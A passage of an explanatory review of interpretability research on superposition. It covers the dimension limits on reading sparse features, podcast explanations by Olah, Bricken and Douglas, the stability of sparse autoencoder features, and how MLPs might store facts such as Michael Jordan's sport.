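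The formula makes sense if we think of the measurements as identifying which features are active. There are roughly (m/k)ᵏ ways to choose k features out of m, so specifying one choice takes about k log₂(m/k) bits, and each measurement of limited precision provides a limited number of bits. For 20 active features out of a million, k log(m/k) is about 216, using natural logarithms and ignoring a constant factor. Doubling the total number of features raises this only to about 230, whereas doubling the number active at once raises it to about 405.

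Olah's phrase "with very high probability" applies to matrices chosen at random, which usually have the property the theorem needs, but a trained network's directions may not have it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that spreading the directions out is not enough to ensure it. For example, the three arrows cancel even though they are as far apart as they can be.

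### Reading features in one step

A layer of a neural network takes all its readings of the input in a single step instead of running ℓ1 minimisation. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish the claim that a network represents features linearly from the claim that a linear reading can recover them, which people often treat as the same. They proved that linear recovery needs nearly k² dimensions instead of k.

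This is because small errors can add up. If k active features all leak into a reading with the same sign, each leak has to be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Among random directions, halving the typical overlap takes four times as many dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the square of k. Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't change this growth rate. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so it can't separate "present" from "absent" if the linear readings had them in the wrong order.

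This does not contradict the toy model, where the ReLU is essential, because Garg and colleagues require the reading to work for every combination of k features. On average, the ReLU can help a great deal. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU reading explains nearly all of each one's variance, while the best linear reading never explains more than half.

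Requiring a linear reading to succeed on every combination of active features may also be too strict. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) assumes random feature directions and studies how often a linear reading fails for a given set of active features. With random directions, the leaks have mixed signs and largely cancel.

| Way of reading | Must work for | Dimensions needed, up to constants |
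| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Every combination of k features | k log(m/k) |
| One linear reading | Every combination of k features | Nearly k², times a logarithm |
| One linear reading, random directions | A given combination, with high probability | k log m |

The difference is large in practice. For 20 active features out of a million and a permitted error of 0.5, the construction that covers every combination needs about 88,000 dimensions. Vompa's condition needs about 3,100, if a 1% chance of failure is acceptable and there is no other noise. GPT-3's activation vectors have 12,288. Both requirements are sufficient, but smaller numbers might also work. Olah's conclusion that a network can hold many more concepts than dimensions still holds, but he doesn't mention that the number of concepts it can use depends on how it reads them.

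### Do correlated features pack better?

Fridman asked how many concepts a network can hold. Olah expected the number of parameters to set one limit, because features need weights to connect them. A result by Adler and Shavit, which Shi and colleagues describe, supports this expectation for one family of logical tasks. A network with layers of width m and a fixed number of layers can compute at most about m²/log m outputs, slightly fewer than the m² weights in a layer. Olah did not expect the number of nearly perpendicular directions to be the limit, because it grows exponentially. He added that the situation was "probably even better than that", because some features tend to occur together and others rarely do, and networks could use this to pack them.

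Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so that half of the claim is easy to accept. The half about features that often occur together is harder to accept, because in the usual account they are the worst ones to overlap.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and cut the text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs. They recorded which words appeared in each chunk as a list of ones and zeros. They trained the toy model's network, including its ReLU, to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million of these lists. The features were known exactly, as in the toy model, but they now had the correlations of real text.

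The network used the overlaps. When "Christmas" was the only word present, the network's output for it was about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supplied some of the rest, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test chunks containing "Christmas". The network could barely represent "Beatles" on its own, but in context it explained more than half of that word's variance. Prieto and colleagues call this effect constructive interference. If "December" appears without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU reduce the false output for "Christmas".

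The months formed a ring in calendar order because January shares more chunks with December and February than with August. A linear reading explained 98% of the months' variance, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular. This qualifies what Olah told the researchers in 2023 about sparsity, which is essential when features are independent. Strongly correlated features can share dimensions without it, and even without a ReLU. The ring is also relevant to his remark about manifolds. It came from twelve ordinary features with one direction each, so a ring alone doesn't show that a model treats the month as a position on a circle.

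A network relies more on correlations when it has fewer dimensions. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a circle, the ReLU network arranged them in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours letting correlated features share directions. Filtering out interference takes an arrow of about length 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. When correlated features share directions, the total can be as low as the number of dimensions.

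These results support Olah's guess, but a word that the network recovers with help from its usual neighbors is hard to recover without them. The network could recover "mbar", an abbreviation for millibar, among other words about air pressure but not elsewhere, and Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as the kind of combination a model might need to handle. Prieto and colleagues don't report a matching run with the correlations removed, so it isn't clear how many extra features the correlations make room for. They found similar clusters and a ring of months in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen, not to predict the next one.

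### The telescope

By the time of the interview, Olah was much more hopeful than in 2023, when he had called superposition his "real fear". He told Fridman that he had long half expected to end up explaining why the problem was intractable, but that "a very natural simple technique just works". The technique was the sparse autoencoder, which his team used on a one-layer model in 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. He called the interpretable features it found "non-trivial validation of linear representations and superposition".

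His analogy gives reason for some caution, since working engines did not prove that caloric existed. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

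A sparse autoencoder also has a harder task than compressed sensing, which assumes that the matrix A is known. The autoencoder has to learn the directions as well as the strengths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the data nearly determine the directions. If the features appear in enough different combinations, any other efficient list of directions must use at least twice as many features at once on some inputs. Correlated features are a problem here because some combinations are rarer than others, as with words like "Christmas" and "December".

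Olah compares sparse autoencoders to a telescope. Better autoencoders reveal more features, as better telescopes reveal fainter stars, but researchers still see only a small fraction of what is there. The rest is "a kind of dark matter", and some of it may always take too much computation to find. The comparison suits rare features, but it suits latents less well because a star exists whether or not anyone looks at it, whereas an autoencoder can produce a latent, such as "starts with E, except elephant", that may not be a feature of the model.

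Vompa gives another reason why some features might remain undetected. A standard sparse autoencoder detects features in a single step, so it has the same limits as a linear reading. A transformer could in principle refine its reading over several layers, which would let it pack features more densely than the autoencoder can separate. A larger autoencoder of the same design would not necessarily find these features. Vompa's alternative makes a first estimate, computes which part of the activation vector that estimate fails to explain, and revises the estimate over several rounds.

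## Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas on the Dwarkesh Podcast

In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, eight months before Olah's interview with Fridman, Patel interviewed Bricken, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic, and Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models. Both guests tried to explain superposition. The three are friends, and Patel kept asking for definitions, including some that his guests struggled to give.

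### Parameters and dimensions

Superposition comes up at 1:07, when Patel asks why a bigger model learns more from the same data. Bricken's "very naive take" is that a model that has to predict the whole internet is "dramatically underparameterized", so it compresses what it learns, with some interference as a result. A bigger model, he says, can have cleaner representations. When Patel asks him to explain, Bricken says the network in *Toy Models of Superposition* learns to pack in more features "than it has parameters".

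Elhage and colleagues wrote "dimensions", not "parameters". Parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts, while dimensions are the numbers in one activation vector. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but its activation vectors have 12,288 dimensions. It would need more than 175 billion features to have superposition by Bricken's wording, but only 12,289 by the paper's. Even the pentagon wouldn't count as superposition by Bricken's wording, because the network that fits five features into two dimensions has 15 parameters (ten weights and five biases).

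Taken literally, his explanation would mislead a listener into thinking that superposition is a shortage of parameters, and that adding some anywhere in the network would relieve it. Extra layers add parameters without giving the activation vectors more dimensions. The number of parameters matters in a different way, as the ceiling Olah described to Fridman.

"Underparameterized" is also confusing because people normally use it to compare parameters with training data. A network can have far more parameters than training examples and still have to fit its features into a narrow layer. Patel remembers the word as "overparameterized" and asks about that, so Bricken has to repeat himself. Bricken had explained superposition better fifty minutes earlier, when he described the residual stream as one vector with many others packed into it.

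His answer to Patel's original question doesn't quite follow from the toy model either. In the run with 400 features, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. As long as there are features left to learn, the network uses the extra dimensions to represent them, so each feature has no more space than before.

### What has to be sparse

Bricken says superposition occurs when data is high-dimensional and sparse, and by "sparse" he means that any given data point doesn't appear very often. In the paper, "sparse" describes the features, regardless of how often inputs repeat.

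Data can have one kind of sparsity without the other. In the toy experiment at 0% sparsity, every training example is a new list of five random numbers, so almost no data point appears twice. The network still represents only two features, at right angles. If the training data were instead five examples repeated forever, each with a different feature at full strength and the other four off, every data point would be common, but the network could still store all five features without error by arranging them in a pentagon with a suitable bias. A listener using Bricken's definition would expect superposition in the first case and not in the second.

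Bricken's examples of sparsity are better than his definition. He says there is only one Dwarkesh, and only one shirt like the one Patel is wearing. These are features that seldom occur, which is the sense of sparsity used in the paper.

He then turns to sparse autoencoders, which his team had used to get much cleaner features than single neurons provide in a 2023 paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*. He suggests thinking of this as "undoing the compression". Patel later describes the result to his audience as a larger space "where we know what each dimension actually corresponds to". Both descriptions assume there is an original list of features to recover, as in the toy model.

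### Four answers

An hour later, Patel asks whether features are really the fundamental units of what happens in a model, and then what a feature is. He gets four answers in under a minute.

Bricken first says that a feature is a direction in activation space. This definition is incomplete, because even a plane contains infinitely many directions and the toy network uses only five of them.

His next answer is a hidden variable "that has causal influence over the system you're observing". This is stricter, because testing it means changing the variable and seeing whether the output changes. It also doesn't require each feature to have its own direction. In Nanda's example of three features at different positions along one line, each could influence the output even though they share a direction.

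Bricken then says that something is a feature if you call it one, and that this definition is tautological. He is probably half joking, but Elhage and colleagues also admitted that their preferred definition was slightly circular.

Douglas gives the easiest definition to remember when he says a feature is whether something is on or off, much as neuroscientists talk about a neuron activating. He calls this very rough, and it leaves out how strong a feature is. Together they add that the neuron has to correspond to something in particular, a condition Bricken starts to state and Douglas finishes.

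These answers need different kinds of evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, including that its value can be read from the activation vector, that its direction has been found, and that changing it changes behaviour in the expected way. They cite an experiment with known features in which an autoencoder found 22 directions almost exactly. For two of them, the matching latent was inactive whenever the feature was present, so switching it off had no effect. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, this happened for up to 17. Those features would count as found under Bricken's first definition, but the latents don't meet his second.

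Patel objects that birds, love, deception and holding a complicated proof in one's head seem too different to all be features. Bricken replies that they are all discrete units that get their meaning from their connections to other things. If features have to be discrete, his account is at least falsifiable.

### What would prove the picture wrong

Patel asks what Bricken could discover that would convince him this was the wrong way to think about models. Bricken says it would be a good criticism if the features weren't predictive, or if they only sorted the data into clusters. For example, a feature might fire for marriage, but turning it up might not change the model's output in any way related to marriage.

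Either result would discredit the features researchers had found. But a defender could still blame the autoencoder and say researchers hadn't yet discovered the model's real features.

Bricken's last possibility is a more serious threat. His team had briefly tried their methods on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and he thinks the representations there may well form a dense manifold. One could move continuously across such a surface and find meaningful behaviour at every point, so there would be no natural place to divide one feature from the next.

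This could be hard to detect from an autoencoder's output. Shi and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can approximate a curved feature with several directions, each covering a small part of the curve, and that a finer approximation requires more directions. A larger autoencoder would therefore produce more latents with narrower meanings, and each might look sensible.

About fifteen minutes later, Patel returns to the subject, worried that there seems to be no alternative hypothesis that could invalidate the approach. Bricken says there are alternatives but doesn't give one. He admits that he is "less sympathetic" to them because he has worked on superposition for years, and especially because his team's recent work has been so successful.

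### Birds and anthrax

Bricken raises feature splitting himself, as a difficulty in defining a feature. Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose how many latents it has. An autoencoder with few latents might learn one for birds, while a larger one learns separate latents for ravens, eagles and sparrows, whose directions all lie close to that of the single bird latent. Bricken says the autoencoder will find as many features as it has the capacity to learn, though at some point it may start fitting noise.

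Bricken sees a practical use for this. Suppose a model has a thousand neurons and researchers want to know whether it represents anthrax. An autoencoder with 2,000 latents may have only a general one for biology, and a latent for anthrax may not appear until there are a million. Researchers could avoid training the full million by training a finer autoencoder only on inputs that activate something near the biology direction, then repeating the process with narrower topics. Douglas points out that this fails if the model groups anthrax with coffee cans instead of biology. Bricken would be surprised by that, but says somebody has to check.

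Bricken has some evidence that the features are real. Two models that started from different random weights both had a feature for Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, and the feature's directions in the two models were very similar. However, he couldn't give summary statistics, and a match on one feature is weak evidence about the thousands of others.

### Two tests of the list

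In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find a canonical list of features. Such a list would have to be unique, complete and atomic, which means no entry could be broken into smaller ones.

They first moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vectors carried information that had been missing, while one that made the reconstruction worse duplicated something already there. In one comparison on GPT-2, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Much of what the larger autoencoder added was therefore new, which a listener wouldn't expect from Bricken's bird example.

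The longer lists had a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours using few latents at a time, which can push a larger autoencoder towards the nine combinations even if the network itself keeps colour and shape separate.

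To look for combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions that a first one had learned. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a tree like Bricken's, Einstein would have to hang from several branches at once. But the decomposition was far from complete, since the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the first one's directions. It also has the same bias toward sparse answers that was already under suspicion. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

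Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested uniqueness more directly. They trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of one run with those of another, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

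Two runs on the small model Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. Many of these unmatched latents made sense, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Runs with more latents shared a smaller fraction of them, whereas one would hope for a larger fraction if the runs were approaching a true list of features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a universal list of the features the model uses.

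This matters because, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, agreement between runs is a precondition for finding the true features. Agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the true ones, since every run could make the same mistake.

### How much runs disagree

Later work gives very different figures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 latents at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256. Paulo and Belrose had also found that an older type of autoencoder learned more consistent features across training runs than the newer type did. A single percentage therefore depends at least as much on how the autoencoder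 was trained as on the language model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a latent from one run had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average. Few latents were near that average, because most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable latents mattered much less. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones to make up for their firing less often. They tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Taken together, the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same part of the activation space, but each run divided it along different directions. This is roughly what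 one would expect if part of the space had no natural divisions, as in Bricken's dense manifold, although features that overlap too much to separate could also produce it.

### The atomic theory

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a true list could exist despite this disagreement. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum y = Az, as in compressed sensing. The matrix A contains M directions, the strengths in z are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero at once.

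They need two more assumptions. The first, slightly stricter than the condition for compressed sensing, is that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. The second, which they call richness, is that every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary too freely to keep any fixed proportions.

Given these assumptions, they proved that only one list of M directions, ignoring order, can describe every vector exactly with K features at a time. No list can do this with fewer than K, and any list shorter than M must sometimes use at least 2K. The theorem doesn't exclude longer lists, since one can always add a direction that no input uses.

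Richness is a strong requirement, and Leask and colleagues' coloured shapes fail to meet it in two ways. A plain square is never both red and blue, and blue and square are each either on or off, so one "blue square" latent can replace two separate ones. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, one latent with one strength could no longer reproduce both. The example is therefore compatible with the theorem, and the disagreement is about how freely a real model's features combine.

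Real autoencoders probably have fewer than M latents, and they reconstruct vectors only approximately. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved that such an autoencoder, if it is sufficiently good and allowed the right number of active latents, recovers the most common features first. This proof also assumes, among other things, that no two features always appear together. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, an autoencoder with a hundred times as many latents is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features. Their simulated autoencoders did much better.

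### When the parent comes back

The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that a general latent can disappear as an autoencoder gets more latents and then return as it gets more still. Suppose a model represents a text about dogs as "pet" plus "dog", and one about cats as "pet" plus "cat". An autoencoder with one latent available for these features will learn a general pet latent. With two, it does best to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so the general latent disappears, which is the splitting that Bricken describes. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so the general latent should return.

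Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found examples of this in autoencoders trained on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each pair of starting letters, the table gives the share of inputs that activated the latent for "starts with a".

| Latents in the autoencoder | ah | ab | ap | as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
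| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the largest autoencoder could use 128 latents at a time, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the smaller ones also use 128, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents, and less from the total number of latents, which Bricken emphasised.

They also tested whether the same features appear in larger autoencoders. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. This doesn't necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose, because those matches involve only about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the largest autoencoder's total. A core of common features can be stable while most of a large autoencoder's latents change from run to run. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, between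 26% and 59% of the directions matched.

These results support the idea of a stable core, but they don't show that a language model has one complete list of features. The experiments used two embedding models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the residual stream, which Bricken was talking about, a natural next place to test the theory.

The theory also assumes that activation vectors are sums of feature directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training produces such sums in networks that learn to classify their inputs. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as the correct answers depend on, the part of its best representation that affects the answers is linear. If the underlying variables are also sparse and their directions well-behaved, compressed sensing can recover each variable. If the layer has fewer dimensions than the task needs, the best representation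 is generally nonlinear. In simulations that needed eight dimensions, a nonlinear network beat a linear one whenever the layer had fewer than eight, and both made almost no error when it had eight or more.

This is a problem for Bricken's account, in which superposition arises because the model is too small for what it has to predict. In Zhou and Klindt's setting, features stop being directions that add up when a layer is too small. Their proof of this assumes that all the underlying variables can vary at once, so it doesn't cover strictly sparse features.

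## 3Blue1Brown's example of a stored fact

Nanda, Olah and Bricken mostly explain how a network can hold many features in one vector, while Grant Sanderson's lesson of 31 August 2024 explains what a network might do with those features. He asks how a language model given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" arrives at "basketball", and builds a single neuron that could supply the answer.

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between the vectors of different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each vector separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a bias, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the original vector. According to Sanderson and Sun, each MLP in GPT-3 maps 12,288 numbers to 49,152 neurons and then back to 12,288 numbers. The model's 96 MLPs contain about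 116 billion of its 175 billion parameters, so they have the capacity to store many facts.

### One neuron for one name

Sanderson supposes that the model has a direction M for the first name Michael, a direction J for the surname Jordan and a direction B for basketball. Each row of the first matrix produces one neuron. If one row is M + J, its dot product with the incoming vector E is

(M + J)·E = M·E + J·E

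This value is 2 for the full name and at most 1 for anything else. A bias of −1 lowers these values to 1 and at most 0, and ReLU turns anything negative into 0. The neuron therefore acts as an AND gate, active only when both names are present. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's column in the second matrix and adds the result to the output. If this neuron's column is B, the neuron adds basketball only to the vector for Michael Jordan.

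| Name | M·E | J·E | Sum with bias | After ReLU | The neuron adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

Without the ReLU, the neuron would subtract the basketball direction, B, from the vector for Tim Duncan, even though he played basketball. With the ReLU, the neuron adds nothing to his vector, so a separate neuron has to store the fact that he played. Sanderson suggests that the column could include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 as well as B.

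He states most of his assumptions openly:

- The three directions exist and are nearly perpendicular.
- A dot product of 1 means that a name is present, and zero or less means that it is absent. He sets aside what a value above 1 would mean.
- Attention has already copied "Michael" to the vector at "Jordan", since the two names are separate tokens.
- Training has produced this row, this bias and this column.
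- The nonlinear function is ReLU, although many models use a smoother version, GELU.

The assumption about dot products rules out two sources of error. If a vector could contain M at strength 2, the neuron would respond to the name Michael alone as it does to Michael Jordan. The assumption also excludes interference, which nearly perpendicular directions would normally cause. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an on–off version of this gate with random feature directions. By its formulas, if 20 features out of a million are active in a vector of GPT-3's size, the sum for Michael Phelps is typically off by about 0.06. The error is positive half the time, and with a bias of exactly −1 the neuron then adds a little of the basketball direction.

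A more negative bias fixes this. The cut-off has to lie between 1 and 2, and the best value is about 1.6, above the midpoint, because half-matching pairs far outnumber full matches. Roughly 3,200 dimensions are then enough to compute all 500 billion possible pairs correctly on nearly every input. Interference is therefore not a serious objection to Sanderson's gate. But Li and colleagues give every pair its own output unit, which would take 500 billion neurons, more than GPT-3 has.

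The worked example takes nearly eleven minutes of the video, from 4:38 to 15:24. After he finishes counting GPT-3's parameters, Sanderson asks whether real models store facts this way, and says that a neuron devoted to one clean feature, such as Michael Jordan, seems to be very rare. He explains superposition from about 17:40 to 21:30, but spends most of that time on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space, including a demonstration that contained an error. He doesn't return to neurons until 20:40, when he suggests that GPT-3's MLPs might probe for far more than 50,000 features, each of which would appear as a combination of neurons. The video therefore shows every step of a method that real models probably don't use, but has no worked example of superposition.

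### The study behind the example

Sanderson says a conversation with Neel Nanda inspired the layout of the lesson. Nanda co-wrote the Google DeepMind study that Sanderson mentions at the start. That study, *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), investigates how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. It uses 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

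To find where the answer arises, Google DeepMind's researchers replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, and measured how much the output changed. They also replaced parts with their average values to see which the model needed. These experiments pointed to three stages. Attention in the first two layers gathers the pieces of a name at its last token. The MLPs in the next five layers turn the name into a vector from which a linear map can extract the sport. Later attention heads, the units that make up an attention step, carry the sport to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 carried much of this information. When the researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a linear map based on the head's weights, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%.

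For two-token names, the first stage roughly added a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. This supports Sanderson's assumption that something like M + J arrives at the token "Jordan".

Google DeepMind's researchers couldn't explain the middle stage. In their post on the MLPs, they give Sanderson's gate in one line, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), as the simplest way to compute an AND. Using one such neuron per athlete would involve no superposition, so they tested a looser version, in which many neurons each compute an AND directly from the name and together produce all the facts the model stores about the athlete. They rejected this version after three tests.

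Cutting the connections between the five MLPs clearly damaged the model's recall, especially cutting those from the first MLP. If the neurons worked directly from the name, the MLPs would not depend on one another.

If a column held basketball, the Bulls and 23 together, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The researchers disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only moderate correlation was between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance, perhaps because both answers are years.

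The most elaborate test measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the two halves would predict. The measure is the neuron's value for Michael Jordan, minus its values for another Michael and another Jordan, plus its value for someone with neither name. For Sanderson's neuron this gives 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0 before the ReLU and 1 after it, so the ReLU computes the whole AND. In the Pythia neurons that contributed most directly to the answer, the nonlinear function typically supplied only about 23% of the effect. The rest was already in the input, so earlier neurons had computed it.

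It makes sense for a model to use several steps, because a single row can't separate the right names from swapped ones. Suppose one neuron should fire for every basketball player, including Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. A row that adds up all four names gives 2 for both players, but also for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. No other row fixes this, because the two real names contain the same four parts as the two swapped names, so each pair's readings must add up to the same total.

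A model could get around this by first giving each full name a vector unlike that of any other name, even one with the same surname, and then looking up the sport in a later layer. The researchers called this "hash and lookup", after hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated codes. The strict version of this hypothesis also failed, because the sport became easier to read gradually, instead of appearing when the lookup began, and the MLPs responded more strongly to known names than to unfamiliar ones. But the MLPs did break up most of the additive structure of the names, so a looser version may be partly right.

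The researchers did find one fairly clean neuron, which responded to baseball rather than to a person. Disabling it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

The researchers concluded that they had "mostly failed" at the ambitious version of their goal. One possible explanation is that memorised facts leave little structure to discover, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help in working out anyone else's. The study also had only 1,500 facts to explain five MLPs of about 10,000 neurons each. Sanderson tells viewers that the researchers located facts in the MLPs and that a full explanation is still missing, but he doesn't mention that they had tested and rejected a more flexible version of his gate.

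### More AND gates than neurons

GPT-3's MLPs have about 4.7 million neurons. If each person needed a separate neuron, the model could recognise at most 4.7 million people, with no neurons left for anything else. Sanderson answers that the model can represent many more features by using nearly perpendicular directions. That explains how a layer could store the features, but computing an AND also requires a nonlinear step, and each MLP has only 49,152 ReLUs.

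The main experiment of *Toy Models of Superposition* involves only storage. Computing in superposition means producing more new features than there are neurons to compute them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) uses essentially this definition, comparing the number of neurons in a layer with the number of its output features.

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the same gate as Sanderson and show how to share neurons between gates. Each of their neurons connects to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 unless at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether Michael and Jordan are both present, they average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both.

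Suppose there are 10,000 features and 50,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with a probability of 5%. Michael and Jordan then share about 125 neurons. If only these two features are active, all 125 neurons have the value 1, so their average is 1. Michael and Phelps also share about 125 neurons, but only about six of these also connect to Jordan and become active, so their average is about 0.05. In this way, 50,000 neurons provide readings for nearly 50 million pairs of features, about a thousand pairs per neuron.

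The readings get worse as more features become active:

| Average reading for a pair | 2 active features | 10 active features | 20 active features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both present | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| One present | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Neither present | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

When 20 features are active, a half-matching pair gives almost as high a reading as a true pair gives when nothing else is active. This scheme therefore depends on sparsity, as storage does.

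Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights allows similar readings. Successfully reading "Michael and Jordan" with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses that combination.

The small errors in these readings accumulate if another layer uses them as inputs. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers that reduce the errors. With these layers, a network of width d can run a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step, if few of them are active at once.

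Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, explain why the number of weights limits how many features a network can compute, as Olah expected. The weights have to encode which ANDs the network computes. Specifying m′ ANDs takes roughly m′ log m′ bits, but n neurons with n² weights between them hold only about n² bits, so the network can compute at most about n²/log n features. For the 50,000 neurons in the example above, this limit is about 230 million, ignoring constant factors, so the 50 million pairs are within it. The number of features a network can store grows much faster, exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit on computation and makes no errors, provided that only a few features are active.

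Stored facts can approach a similar limit. Sanderson's neuron uses 24,576 weights in GPT-3, half in its row and half in its column. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, point out that storing facts in individual neurons is less efficient than what language models achieve. In their design, each neuron takes the dot products of the name's vector with two random vectors and multiplies them, so no neuron stands for a single name. The second matrix combines the answers to all the stored facts, using the pattern of neuron values that each name produces. This is roughly equivalent to comparing a new name with every stored name and squaring each overlap.

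Squaring distinguishes Michael Duncan from the real players. His name half matches both Michael Jordan's and Tim Duncan's, so without squaring his basketball response would be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as theirs. With squaring, his response is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while theirs is still 1. Other stored facts add noise of about √(F log F/(md)), where F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons and d is the number of entries in each vector. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of weights, not just the number of neurons. Garcia and colleagues showed that MLPs of this kind work inside a transformer block on an artificial recall task, but they designed the weights themselves rather than finding them in a language model.

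Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extends the idea from AND gates to small networks inside a larger one. How many fit again depends on how many parameters they have, not how many neurons. The original calculation underestimated how errors grow over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this by changing the design. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected design with hand-coded weights. The design worked under some conditions, but networks small enough to run on a laptop left little room for superposition.

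### Do trained networks do this?

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced an apparent case of computation in superposition arising through training to a flaw in the set-up. A network with 50 neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, and it did better than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. The set-up mixed other inputs into the correct answers, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed this mixing.

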